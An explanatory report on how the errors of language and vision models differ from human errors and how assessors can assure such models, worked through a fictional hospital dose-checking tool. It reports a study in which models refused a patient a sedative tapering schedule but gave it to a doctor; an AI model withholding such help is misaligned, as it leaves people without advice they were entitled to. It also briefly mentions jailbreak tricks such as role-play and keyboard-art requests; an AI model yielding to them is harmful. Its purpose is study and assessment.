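# How the errors of large neural models differ from human errors, and what it takes to assure such models before deployment

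## Background: the models, their errors and what assurance means

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Given a question, a half-finished letter or a page of code, it computes how probable each possible next piece of text is, adds one piece and repeats the process. Most current language models, and many models that label or describe pictures, share a design called the transformer, which relates all parts of an input to one another. On many tasks, these models now give as many right answers as people do. But their errors may occur on different cases, take different forms and lack the warning signs that people have learned to look for in each other.

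This matters to an assessor, meaning anyone who must decide whether an organisation may use such a system, such as a hospital safety officer or an inspector at a railway regulator. Most of the checks an assessor inherits, such as second signatures and rest breaks, were developed to deal with human mistakes. The assessor needs to find out how well they catch a model's mistakes.

### How the models produce text and read images

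A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The usual way to make them is byte-pair encoding, which Baptista, Stuart and Tran (2026) illustrate in *Large Language Models* with the string "abcababc". The most frequent pair of neighbours is "ab", so the procedure replaces each "ab" with a new symbol, "d", and the string becomes "dcddc". Repeating this over a very large collection of text yields a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens, in which most common words are a single token.

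The network takes the tokens so far and computes a score for every token in the vocabulary. A standard formula, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, compares the next step to throwing a dart at a line of length 1. Each token owns a stretch of the line as long as its probability, and whichever token the dart hits comes next. A token with probability 0.45 owns the longest stretch in his example, and the dart still misses it more often than not. The probability of a whole passage is the product of the steps:

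P(w₁, …, w_T) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(w_T | w₁, …, w_T₋₁)

Developers set these probabilities by training the network on a huge body of text. They adjust its parameters, often many billions of numbers, to give a higher probability to the token that actually came next. To do this, they minimize the average of −log P(next token | earlier tokens). An actual next token that the network gave a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the sum being averaged, and one it gave 0.01 adds 4.61. The formula does not include whether the text is true. As Aboulalaâ puts it, "no term in its objective refers to the world", and a high probability means that a continuation is typical of the text.

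Typical text is often true, which is a large part of why the models are useful. But suppose that after "The capital of Australia is" a model gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.70, "Sydney" 0.25 and everything else 0.05 (invented figures). If it samples from these probabilities, one answer in four will be "Sydney", in a sentence just as fluent as the correct one. Deployed systems do remove some unlikely tokens before sampling, and Aboulalaâ explains why. If implausible tokens hold 3% of the probability at each step, the chance of sampling at least one of them in 500 tokens is 1 − 0.97⁵⁰⁰, which is practically 1, and the model then builds on whatever it has written. A common remedy keeps only the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a threshold of 0.90 to 0.95. With a threshold of 0.90, "Sydney" stays in the set because it is plausible, even though it is false.

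The same limitation applies to logic as to fact. Baptista and colleagues note that the method has no rigorous logical or inferential constraints, so a model generates valid and invalid conclusions in the same way, as continuations of the text. Reasoning models, which developers train to write out intermediate steps before answering, also produce those steps this way. Later rounds of training can reward answers that human raters like or that match a known solution. This makes correct output more likely, but it does not add a checking step as the model writes. A finished product may include a check, such as a calculator or a search of trusted documents, in which case the assessor has to evaluate the product with that check in place.

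Nothing in a language model's basic procedure guarantees a true or valid answer, and the assessor needs only this point. Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist who studies human judgment, goes further in Scientific American's *What we risk when we confuse AI and human intelligence* (2026), arguing that a language model "cannot represent truth in the first place". That is an opinion about what happens inside the network. It does not follow from the training formula alone, since a network might come to track truth because doing so helps it predict text.

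Transformers process images in much the same way as text. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) describes cutting each picture into square patches and feeding them to a transformer as if they were words. A picture 224 pixels on each side, cut into 16-pixel squares, gives 14 × 14 = 196 patches. The network converts each patch into a list of numbers, adds a code for its position and relates every patch to every other. At the start of training, these codes carry no information about which patches are next to each other, so the network must learn the layout of a picture from examples, and it does so when given enough of them. After training on about 300 million labelled images, and further training on the test's own categories, the largest version correctly labelled 88.55% of the test pictures in ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs.

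Such a classifier computes a score for each possible label and outputs the label with the highest score. No separate step checks whether the object is really there. Baptista and colleagues explain that vision-language models, which take images and text together, commonly convert the picture into the same kind of numerical representation as the words, then write about it token by token. A false sentence about an X-ray can therefore arise in the same way as "Sydney" did.

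### How people err

Much of the vocabulary for human error comes from the psychologist James Reason. *To Err is Human* (2000), an American report on patient safety from the Institute of Medicine, gives his definition of an error as a planned series of mental or physical actions that fails to achieve its intended result for reasons other than chance. A slip is a failure to carry out a sound plan, as when a doctor picks the right drug and means to write 1 mg but writes 10 mg. A lapse is the same kind of failure but cannot be observed, and is typically a failure of memory. In a mistake, the action goes as planned but the plan is wrong, as when a doctor prescribes for a disease the patient does not have.

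Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), collects industrial cases of each kind of error. HSE's *Reducing error and influencing behaviour* (1999) describes a lapse by an experienced tanker driver, who broke off filling his vehicle to answer a telephone, then came back and drove away with the hose still attached. About a tonne of flammable liquid escaped. It also describes a mistake by an operator who ignored a tank's high-level alarms, believing it still took about 30 minutes to fill and could not be full so soon. The inlet pipe was wider than before, so the tank filled faster and overflowed.

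HSE says human failure is "not random" and lists conditions that make it more likely, including distraction, time pressure, workload and poor design. Reason (2000), in *Human error*, adds fatigue and inexperience, and observes that the same circumstances can provoke similar errors in different people. Employers can use these patterns to design safeguards, such as limiting shifts to reduce fatigue and having supervisors watch newcomers. Reason pictures an organisation's defences as slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes that open, close and move. Harm usually occurs only when the holes in many slices line up.

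Hesitation is the warning sign that colleagues use most informally, and the evidence for it is thinner. *What causes medication administration errors in a mental health hospital?*, a qualitative study with nursing staff, describes a newly qualified nurse who was unsure how to space out "when required" doses. A question from her would have exposed the gap in her knowledge. But most of the errors in that study involved slips and lapses (16) rather than mistakes (five). One experienced nurse had a prescription for codeine in front of her but gave the patient co-codamol, which he had been taking until shortly before. She was busy, and her account mentions no doubt. The tank operator was also sure of himself. So the rule that people err where their knowledge is weak, and hesitate when they do, fits some mistakes well but fits slips rather badly.

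Reason's scheme is also hard to apply to machines, because it depends on intention. The doctor can say that she meant 1 mg. When a language model writes 10 mg, an assessor cannot tell from the output alone whether the "plan" or the "action" failed, or whether that distinction means anything for a network. The assessor can still sort model errors by what is wrong with the answer and how much harm it could do.

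### The claim that model errors are different

The best-known account of how AI errors differ from human ones is *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes* (2025), by Bruce Schneier, a security specialist, and Nathan Sanders, a data scientist. It starts with the patterns in human error. People make mistakes at the edges of what they know, their mistakes cluster, they perform worse when tired or distracted, and someone who gets calculus wrong is also likely to say "I don't know" when asked about it. Because these patterns are known, casinos rotate their dealers and surgical teams count their instruments.

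Language models, in their account, do not follow this pattern. Errors come at seemingly random times and are spread more evenly over topics, so a model might be as likely to claim that cabbages eat goats as to make a mistake in calculus. The wrong answers sound as confident as the right ones. Shipton reports in *AI makes mistakes because of its lack of human knowledge, says report* that a paper by the sociologist Harry Collins and colleagues describes a related "response imperative", a tendency of models to answer whether or not they have a reliable basis.

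Schneier and Sanders propose two lines of research, one of which would make model errors more human-like so that existing safeguards apply. For example, training could penalise unintelligible errors more heavily when human raters score a model's answers. However, odd errors can be easy to see, even though they are hard to predict. If errors are human-like, a human reviewer may make the same ones as the model, and then the review adds little.

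Their other proposal is to build new checks for the errors that models do make. Machines do not tire of repetition, so a user can ask the same question several times in different words and combine the answers. Suppose a model gets a yes-or-no question wrong 20% of the time, independently each time it is asked. The majority of three answers is then wrong 10.4% of the time (3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³). If the model instead gets the same fifth of questions wrong every time, the majority is still wrong on 20% of questions, so repetition does not reduce the error rate.

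The essay argues from examples about the models of early 2025 and reports no measurements of its own. It also acknowledges that some model failures resemble human ones. Small changes of wording alter a model's answers, but they also alter people's answers to opinion polls. Some tricks that get a model to break its rules, such as pretending to be someone else, resemble ordinary human deception. Others, such as spelling out a dangerous request in pictures made of keyboard characters, would fool no person. The claim is best treated as a set of hypotheses, most of which can be tested by measurement.

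Testers can check whether a model's errors cluster by topic. If a model answers 100 questions on each of ten topics and makes 50 errors, an even spread would put about five errors in each topic, give or take about two by chance. A count of 41 in one topic and one in each of the others would refute the claim that errors do not cluster, for that model on those questions, even though overall accuracy would still be 95%. Testers can also compare a model's stated confidence with how often it is right, and count how many answers change when they reword a question. They can check whether questions that are harder for people are also harder for the model (difficulty concordance), and whether people and the model fail on the same items more often than their accuracies would predict (error consistency). "Weirdness" is harder to measure. Judges could rate whether a person would plausibly have made a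 given error, but the result would depend on the judges. Fatigue has no direct counterpart in a model, although testers can check whether errors increase as a document or conversation grows longer.

### Verification, validation, assurance and certification

Four terms describe what an assessor does with such measurements. An infusion pump, which feeds a drug into a patient's vein at a set rate, can illustrate all four.

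Verification checks a system against its written specification. For example, a technician sets an infusion pump to 10 millilitres an hour and measures whether the output is within the permitted tolerance. Validation checks whether the system does what its users need under the conditions of use. To validate the pump, nurses set it up on a mock ward, with interruptions and delays, and an observer records whether the dummy patient gets the right dose.

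A system can pass the first check and fail in use. The Institute of Medicine describes an operation in which one of three infusion devices let a drug flow freely into the patient, who received an overdose but recovered. Engineers later tested the device and found it accurate. The nurse had assembled a slightly unfamiliar type of device, and the anaesthetist, delayed by earlier surgery, had only glanced at the set-up. The hospital never established the cause because staff had thrown the tubing away.

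Assurance is justified confidence, based on evidence and argument, that a system meets a stated claim. For example, a hospital's safety committee has assurance about a drug pump if the test results, ward trial and maintenance records together give good reason to believe that the pump will not deliver a dangerous dose. An assurance case is a document that sets out such reasoning. Certification is a formal decision by an authorised body that a system meets a rule or standard. An approved inspection body might, for instance, examine the pump against the relevant standard and issue a certificate. Research papers also use "statistical certification" to mean a calculated confidence bound, which involves no authority and no decision about use.

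### Why equal accuracy does not mean equal risk

Accuracy measures how many errors a system makes, but risk also depends on where the errors fall, who catches them and how much harm the rest cause. Suppose two systems copy the same 1,000 handwritten prescriptions into a hospital's records, and each gets 20 wrong. A pharmacist rereads the 100 with the worst handwriting, because those are the ones human copyists get wrong. For simplicity, assume she catches every error in those 100.

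| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Prescriptions copied | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Errors in total | 20 (2%) | 20 (2%) |
| Errors in the 100 hard-to-read prescriptions (reread) | 18 | 2 |
| Errors in the 900 clear prescriptions (not reread) | 2 | 18 |
| Errors that reach the ward | 2 | 18 |

System A makes the kind of errors the safeguard was designed to catch. System B errs at the same 2% rate on clear and unclear handwriting, which is the even spread that Schneier and Sanders describe, and nine times as many of its errors get through. Systems can also differ in how severe their errors are. If the pharmacist had reread everything and missed one error in ten, two errors would have reached the ward with either system. But B would still be more dangerous if its errors were tenfold overdoses and A's were misspelt street names.

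Agreement between models' answers and people's can mislead in a similar way. Quattrociocchi and his colleagues asked 50 people and six language models to rate the credibility of news sources and justify their ratings. Scientific American reports that even where the ratings were similar, the models' justifications reflected patterns of language, while people referred to facts, earlier events and experience. A written justification is weak evidence of how a person or a model reached a judgment. But if models and people do judge on different grounds, their agreement on familiar sources is a poor guide to whether they will agree on unfamiliar ones.

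The assessor therefore starts by stating precisely what the system must get right. The assessor then compares the system's errors with people's, in vision and in reasoning, and tests whether difficulty, wording or confidence helps predict the system's errors. The next steps are to test logic separately from facts, estimate failure rates, prove what can be proved, and choose reviewers and backup models. All of this goes into the assurance case and any application for certification. The last step is a restricted trial.

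## Stating what the system must get right

The assessor has to replace the claim that a system "works" with a testable one, because "works" does not specify what the system should do, for whom, or how often it may fail. The testable claim has five parts: the system's function, the inputs and conditions it will meet in use, the kinds of failure ranked by severity, the failure rate the organisation will tolerate, and the confidence the evidence must give.

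### A tool that checks medication orders

Suppose a hospital wants a vision-language model to check medication orders. The tool reads a typed order and a photograph of the medicine's label, and outputs whether the total daily dose is allowed. A pharmacist reviews its answers. This example and its numbers are fictional.

One order might be for two tablets six times a day. If the label gives 500 mg of paracetamol per tablet, the patient would take 2 × 500 × 6 = 6,000 mg a day, which exceeds the hospital's adult limit of 4,000 mg. To answer correctly, the tool must read the order and the label, calculate the daily dose, and apply the right limit.

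The tool handles 1,000 orders a day. One in 200 is dangerous, meaning that the dose as written could harm the patient badly enough to need treatment. That makes five dangerous orders a day, or 1,825 a year. This rate is high but plausible. *The frequency and nature of prescribing problems by GPs-in-training (REVISiT)* cites a large study of English general practice that found about one serious error in every 550 prescribed items.

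The hospital claims that the tool marks at most 1 in 1,000 dangerous orders as safe. At that limit, fewer than two dangerous orders a year would reach the pharmacist marked as safe. The word "dangerous" matters because a limit of 1 in 1,000 orders of any kind would allow one dangerous miss a day, a fifth of all the dangerous orders.

| Part of the claim | In the example |
|---|---|
| Function | Report whether the total daily dose is within the hospital's limit |
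| Inputs and conditions | Orders and label photographs from this hospital's wards, as staff really produce them |
| Failure | Passing a dangerous order as safe |
| Tolerated rate | At most 1 in 1,000 dangerous orders |
| Confidence | 95% |

A tool that blocked every order would satisfy this claim, so the hospital also needs a limit on false alarms. If the tool blocked 2% of safe orders, the pharmacist would see about 20 false alarms a day against five real ones.

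The confidence requirement makes the hospital less likely to accept a system that did well in testing by chance. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, illustrates this with a hypothetical chatbot that handles billing disputes. The company will accept the chatbot only if the 95% upper confidence bound on serious failures is below 2.5% of conversations. Tests give an estimate of 1.8% and an upper bound of 2.9%, so the company rejects it. The true rate may well be below 2.5%, but the tests don't show that with 95% confidence.

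Each claim also covers one version of the system. For Zhao, the version includes the model, its standing instructions, any documents it retrieves and the filters around it, and a change to any of these can invalidate earlier evidence.

### The operational profile, and why reliability depends on the user

The distribution of inputs and conditions that a system meets in use is its operational profile. Software engineers have long used it to calculate failure rates:

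failure rate = Σ P(x) × F(x)

Here P(x) is the probability that the system receives input x, and F(x) is 1 if the system fails on x and 0 otherwise. If the model samples its answers, F(x) is the probability that it fails on x.

The formula shows why a count of known faults is a poor measure of reliability. Zhao cites a study of nine large IBM products in which about a third of the observed faults belonged to a class that caused a failure only once in about 5,000 years of use. Removing 100 such faults would prevent 0.02 failures a year, while removing a single fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent 0.2. Testers looking for weaknesses deliberately pick hard cases, which is a good way to find faults but does not show how often users will encounter them.

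It also follows that two people can use the same model and experience different failure rates. This is the central argument of Zhao's position paper, which reports no new experiment. Its main numbers come from *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025), which Zhao co-authored. In that study, GPT-4o correctly answered 90.9% of questions on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, and 55.2% on RACE-H, a set of high-school reading questions. If 10% of a user's questions were like those in RACE-H and the rest like those in BoolQ, the failure rate would be 12.7% (0.9 × 0.091 + 0.1 × 0.448). If 90% were like those in RACE-H, it would be 41.2%. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, which scored 90% on BoolQ and 84% on RACE-H, the same change raises the failure rate only from 10.6% to 15.4%.

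These profiles are assumptions, since nobody measured what real users ask. The GPT-4o figure is also odd, because the smaller GPT-4o-mini scored 82% on RACE-H and the paper's description of its own plots ranks the two models in the opposite order. The arithmetic holds for any model with uneven scores, but 41% is not a reliable estimate for GPT-4o.

Users also word the same request differently. Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, tested 34 models on writing requests phrased in more and less fluent English. A one-point rise on a four-point fluency scale was associated with a rise of only 0.04 to 0.14 points on a five-point scale of answer quality. Another model graded the answers, and its scores agreed only moderately with human ratings.

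*Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* (2025) reports larger effects for questions with a right answer. Researchers took questions that small or older models had answered correctly in standard American English and put them into other dialects, such as Singaporean English. Accuracy fell by 5 to 16 percentage points on BoolQ and by 7 to 20 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Selecting only correctly answered questions exaggerates the drop, because accuracy on those questions could not rise. When the researchers counted every question, accuracy still fell, but by less.

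A model's answer can also depend on who appears to be asking. *IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026) put the same clinical cases to five models, both as a patient's question and as a doctor's consultation. In one case, the patient had ten days of a sedative left and no doctor willing to prescribe more. Claude Opus 4.6 refused to give the patient a schedule for reducing the dose, but gave one when a doctor asked. Where the necessary advice conflicted with the models' safety training, they gave 68.9% of it to patients and 82.0% to doctors. For other advice, the figures were 71.2% and 72.9%. Gringras wrote the cases to provoke this conflict, and the two versions differ in more than the asker's identity. On a related measure of withheld information, the gap also depended on which model graded the answers, and with two of the graders it could have been zero.

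For the hospital, the equivalent might be a ward that uses abbreviations. Suppose the tool misses 1 in 2,000 dangerous orders written out in full, but 1 in 100 of those that use abbreviations. A ward that abbreviates 2% of its orders has a miss rate of 0.69 in 1,000. A ward that abbreviates half of them has a rate of 5.25 in 1,000, more than five times the limit. If the second ward produces only 5% of the dangerous orders, the rate for the whole hospital is 0.92 in 1,000, so the tool meets the claim even though it exceeds the limit in that ward. The hospital should therefore either set the limit for each ward or make every ward write orders in full.

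### Ranking failures by harm

Engineers tend to sort failures by cause. *Failure Modes in LLM Systems* (Vinay, 2025) lists fifteen kinds in three groups of five: reasoning failures, such as invented facts; input and context failures, such as lost text; and system and operational failures, such as a broken connection to another program. This helps developers decide what to repair, but assessors can't use it to decide which failures to tolerate, because the same cause can have trivial or fatal results.

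| Cause, from Vinay's list | Minor result | Severe result |
|---|---|---|
| Invented facts | The tool gives the wrong manufacturer | The tool gives the strength as 50 mg instead of 500 mg, and a large overdose passes |
| Lost text | The date of the order is missing from the report | A second paracetamol order drops out of the daily total |
| Failure of a connected program | The answer arrives a few seconds late | The tool applies the limit for a different drug |

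Medicine already has scales for the severity of errors. *Can a two-hour lecture by a pharmacist improve the quality of prescriptions*, a study in a children's hospital, uses one with seven levels. Level 0 means no error, level 1 an error without harm, level 4 an error that led to further treatment or a longer stay, and level 6 an error that contributed to a death. The levels depend on what happened to the patient, so a tenfold overdose that a nurse noticed in time would rank low. An assessor deciding whether to allow a tool has to rank each failure by what it could do if nobody caught it. The hospital's "dangerous" orders are therefore those that could reach level 4 or above.

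Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, rated potential harm in this way. They took 100 cases based on real requests for specialist advice, listed 4,249 actions that a doctor might take, and had three physicians rate each action. An error counted as severe only if all three agreed. Omissions, which they rated along with harmful recommendations, made up more than 80% of the severe errors. The hospital's ranking should likewise include cases in which the tool gives no answer. The pharmacist loses some time if the tool reports that it cannot read a label, but a patient may miss an urgent dose if it silently leaves an order out of the queue.

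### Choosing the human baseline

The tolerated error rate needs a justification. A common one is a human baseline, which is the measured performance of a stated group of people on the same task under stated conditions. The baseline depends heavily on who those people are and what information and tools they are given.

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes testing AI systems against a representative sample of adults who have at least an upper secondary education and work with the same instructions and tools. That suits its purpose of comparing machine abilities with those of people in general. It would be a poor standard for a tool that checks medication orders, because hospitals give that work to trained staff. Identical conditions can also mislead. A pharmacist who normally sees the patient's kidney results will do worse in a test that provides only the order and the label, and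 the tool will look better than it should.

The human baseline is also higher when people can use AI. In a randomised study of 101 physicians, Wu and colleagues found that those with AI assistance wrote better treatment plans than those with only conventional resources. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), a test of AI systems that build software agents, had two people attempt each task with an AI coding assistant and a soft limit of four hours. The AI system scored below the better of the two on most tasks, but it beat at least one of them on all but three. Whether it is worse than people therefore depends on which person it is compared with, and two people are too few to represent a profession. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests of AI models, asks developers to state the number of human participants, their expertise, the time allowed and any important differences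 between their test and the AI's.

The relevant baseline for the hospital is its current process, in which a pharmacist works at normal speed with the usual records, and the doctor and nurse may catch errors too. If two pharmacists check some high-risk drugs together, their joint performance is the baseline for those drugs.

Even a well-chosen average can hide new kinds of harm. Imagine that over 10,000 dangerous orders, pharmacists working alone miss 100 and the tool misses 50. Only one of the pharmacists' misses is a tenfold overdose, because an order for 20 tablets at once looks absurd to them, but 20 of the tool's misses are. The tool misses half as many dangerous orders overall, but it lets through twenty times as many of the worst errors.

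### A human standard or an absolute one

The best case for a human standard is that rejecting a tool also has consequences. In the cases Wu and colleagues studied, following a model's advice could have led to severe harm 2.9% to 24.6% of the time, depending on the model, while doing nothing could have done so 37% of the time. A hospital that demands near-perfection may keep a process that harms more patients than the tool would have. A human standard also allows for tasks that nobody does very well.

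An absolute standard is based instead on the harm that errors would cause. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) observes that safety-critical fields tie reliability targets to the consequences of failure, and cites the US Federal Aviation Administration's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. The hospital can do the same. If it will accept at most two dangerous misses a year before the pharmacist's review, the limit is 2 ÷ 1,825, or about 1 in 900, which it rounds to 1 in 1,000. This limit does not depend on the choice of comparison group, and errors that people also make still count against the tool. But somebody has to defend the number, and a limit set too low will keep out tools that would save lives.

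The hospital can use both standards, since they address different objections. It can first use the absolute limit to decide whether the tool is safe enough to consider. It then has to show that, at each level of severity, the pharmacist and the tool together miss no more than the present process does. The hospital must separately measure how many of the tool's misses the pharmacist will catch, and the law may impose further requirements.

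### Signs of a badly stated claim

The easiest flaw to spot in a requirement is that it doesn't define failure. *Ontology-Based Contextual AI Evaluations (OB-CAIE) Methodology* (2026) criticizes many AI evaluations for never clearly stating what they test. *Prevalence and Causes of Prescribing Errors* describes a review of 24 studies of junior doctors in which error rates ranged from 2 to 514 per 1,000 items, partly because the studies defined errors differently. A supplier who promises "fewer errors than doctors" could therefore choose almost any rate in that range as the benchmark.

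Some claims use a benchmark in place of the operational profile. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when the two differ. In the study, 1,298 people in Britain assessed medical scenarios with help from one of three language models or, in the control group, from any source they liked. The models on their own named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using them did so in fewer than 34.5%, and did worse than the control group. Many users left out symptoms, and many did not adopt correct suggestions. Two users described a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one was advised to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. Neither scores on medical exam questions nor tests with simulated patients predicted these results. The models are now old, so the percentages may not apply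 to current ones, but exam questions still don't test what happens when a patient forgets to mention a symptom. Testing the hospital's tool on neatly typed orders and well-lit labels would be an equivalent mistake.

Averages can also hide rare severe cases. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) describes a trial of an AI adviser in sixteen Kenyan clinics, where the advice matched local guidelines in 99% of cases. Yet the adviser made actively harmful recommendations in 7.8% of encounters, and clinicians fully or partly adopted them in 59% of those. Follow-up found no injuries from them. If fewer than 1% of the hospital's orders exceeded the limit, a tool that ignored the order and the label and always answered "allowed" would be right more than 99% of the time and miss every dangerous order.

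## Comparing vision errors with people's

The hospital's tool has to read a photograph of a label before it can check a dose. The pharmacist's review can catch only the misreadings that she does not make herself, so the assessor needs to know how many errors she and the tool share.

Most research on this question uses a simpler task, in which people and models name the object in a picture.

### Error consistency and misclassification agreement

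Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, proposed a measure called error consistency. A tester shows a person and a model the same images, marks each answer right or wrong, and counts how often the two marks match. Many matches mean little, because two decision makers who are each right 95% of the time will match on at least 90% of images even if they never fail on the same one. The tester therefore subtracts the agreement that independent errors would produce. If the person is right with probability p₁ and the model with probability p₂:

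expected agreement = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The result is Cohen's kappa (κ), which social scientists also use to measure agreement between raters. A kappa of 1 means the two fail on exactly the same images, and 0 means they share no more errors than chance would produce. A negative value means each tends to be right where the other is wrong.

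Suppose a person and a model each label 1,000 images, with these results:

| | Model right | Model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person right | 750 | 50 | 800 |
| Person wrong | 150 | 50 | 200 |
| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

The marks match on 800 of the 1,000 images, so observed agreement is 0.80. Expected agreement is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74, and kappa is 0.06 ÷ 0.26 = 0.23. Even a kappa this low has a large effect on review. If the errors were independent, the person would be right on 80 of the 100 images that the model gets wrong, but in the example the person is right on only 50.

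Kappa also depends on how far apart the two accuracies are. The person in the example makes 200 errors and the model 100, so the model is right on at least 100 of the images the person gets wrong. Even if the model failed only where the person did, observed agreement would be 0.90 and kappa would be 0.16 ÷ 0.26 = 0.62. If one of the two is always right and the other is not, kappa is 0 however many errors the other makes. An assessor who sees a low kappa should therefore check the two accuracies before concluding that the errors are unrelated.

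Kappa is easiest to interpret when the model and the person are equally accurate. Klein and colleagues (2025) prove in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* that kappa then equals a rate of copying. A model that copied the person's result on 40% of images and responded independently on the rest would have an expected kappa of 0.4.

Misclassification agreement measures how often a person and a model give the same wrong answer to the images they both get wrong. Error consistency doesn't take into account which wrong answers they gave. If the person and the model chose the same wrong label for 20 of their 50 shared errors, their misclassification agreement is 0.40. With 16 labels, two decision makers who picked at random among the 15 wrong ones would match about 7% of the time.

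For the hospital, error consistency helps to show how many of the doses the tool misreads a pharmacist would also misread, and misclassification agreement shows how many of those shared errors would go unnoticed. If both read "500 mg" as "50 mg", their readings match and nobody checks again. If one reads "50 mg" and the other "5,000 mg", the conflict prompts a check. In the worked example, 20 shared errors would go unnoticed and 30 would cause a conflict.

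People's agreement on which pictures are hard can differ from their agreement on the wrong answers. In *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) found that when contrast was very low, people largely failed on the same pictures but seldom gave the same wrong answers. With one kind of local scrambling, people agreed modestly on which pictures were hard but unusually strongly on the wrong answers.

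### How many images a comparison needs

Kappa is noisy because it depends heavily on a small number of errors. Klein and colleagues recommend reporting a confidence interval, which testers can calculate by bootstrapping. In the example, a tester would draw 1,000 images at random from the original 1,000, allowing repeats, and recalculate kappa. After the tester has done this thousands of times, the middle 95% of the kappa values form the interval.

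A standard approximation gives an interval of about 0.16 to 0.30 for the worked example. With only 160 images in the same proportions, the interval would be about 0.05 to 0.41, so the tester could hardly tell a model whose errors are almost independent of people's from one whose errors match a person's nearly as well as another person's do. Some early experiments had 160 images per observer, although averaging over several observers reduces the noise.

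Klein and colleagues advise at least 1,000 trials for each decision maker, with images hard enough that accuracy is ideally about 75% and at most 90%, because easier images produce too few errors to compare. When they reanalysed the best-known set of human and model results, the gap between people and models remained, but every model's interval overlapped with those of the models ranked next to it. A kappa 0.02 higher than a rival's is therefore very weak evidence for a supplier's claim that its model is "more human-like".

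### Findings from 2020 to 2023

The first comparisons are old, but later work still uses their images and human data. In 2020, Geirhos and colleagues tested convolutional networks, then the dominant design for recognising images. These networks build up their answer from small neighbouring regions of a picture. One test used "cue-conflict" images, which combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a dog with the texture of clocks.

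The average kappa on these images was 0.33 between two people and 0.07 between people and ResNet-50, a standard network. CORnet-S, a network modelled on the brain's visual system, also scored 0.07 with people but 0.71 with ResNet-50. The two networks' errors were thus far more alike than two people's, so a network used to check another may miss errors that both make.

A larger study a year later, *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021), compared 90 people with 52 models, including early vision transformers, on 17 sets of images altered in ways that included noise, blur, false colours and rotation. By then, the best models matched or beat people's accuracy on most of the sets. On 12 of the 17 sets, even the most accurate models still made errors quite unlike people's. On the other five (sketches, outlines, silhouettes,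 cue-conflict images and blurred images), people were still more accurate, and models that came closer to their accuracy also made more similar errors.

Differences in accuracy may explain part of this pattern. Klein and colleagues point out that accuracy differed more between models and people than between one person and another, which lowers the highest kappa a model could reach.

The 2021 study also found that training images influenced errors more than network design did. On sketches, kappa was 0.74 between ResNet-50 and VGG-16, which has a different design but trained on the same images. It was 0.44 between two copies of ResNet-50 that had trained on different images. According to Geirhos and colleagues, this is probably because models trained on the same images learn the same shortcuts. Two suppliers' products may therefore share errors even if their designs have little in common.

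Jaini, Clark and Geirhos (2023), in *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers*, then compared two much larger models with people on the 17 image sets. ViT-22B, a vision transformer with 22 billion parameters, had a kappa of 0.26. Imagen, which generates pictures from text, reached 0.31, a record at the time. To classify a picture with Imagen, they added noise to it and had the model restore it once for each possible label, using captions such as "A bad photo of a dog". They took the label whose restored version was closest to the original as the answer.

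Imagen also had a shape bias of 99%, compared with an average of 96% for people. Shape bias is a measure taken from the cue-conflict images:

shape bias = answers that match the shape / (answers that match the shape + answers that match the texture)

The test measures whether a model classifies the clock-textured dog by its shape, as a dog, or by its texture, as a clock. Most earlier models favoured texture. A model that depends on texture may fail when lighting, printing or image compression changes how an object's surface looks.

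Shape bias ignores every answer that names neither the shape nor the texture. Suppose a model sees 1,000 cue-conflict images and names the shape in 95, the texture in 5 and an unrelated object in 900. Its shape bias is 95%, almost the same as a person's, although it gets about 90% of the images wrong. Something like this happened when Jaini and colleagues trained and tested ResNet-50 on noisy images. Its shape bias rose from 21% to 78%, while its accuracy fell from 56% to 43% and its kappa with people fell from 0.21 to 0.18. Shape bias is therefore weak evidence of human-like errors unless testers also report accuracy and kappa.

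### Blurred images and the cause of the gap

Imagen's results suggested that models that learn to generate pictures might see more like people do. In *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026) identified a simpler possible explanation, which is that Imagen first shrinks each picture to 64 by 64 pixels, removing fine detail much as blurring would. They tested this on an open version of CLIP, a model that learns to match pictures with captions and doesn't generate pictures. They left the model unchanged and altered only the pictures it received.

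| | Error consistency with people | Shape bias | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.43 | 96% | 72% |
| ViT-22B | 0.26 | 87% | 80% |
| Imagen | 0.31 | 99% | 71% |
| CLIP model, original pictures | 0.28 | 60% | 78% |
| CLIP model, pictures shrunk to 64 × 64 | 0.35 | 91% | 75% |
| CLIP model, blurred pictures | 0.37 | 96% | 72% |

The average agreement between people is 0.43. Blurring the pictures raised the CLIP model's agreement with people from 0.28 to 0.37, which closes more than half of the gap to that average and puts the model well above Imagen. The people in the comparison had seen the unblurred pictures.

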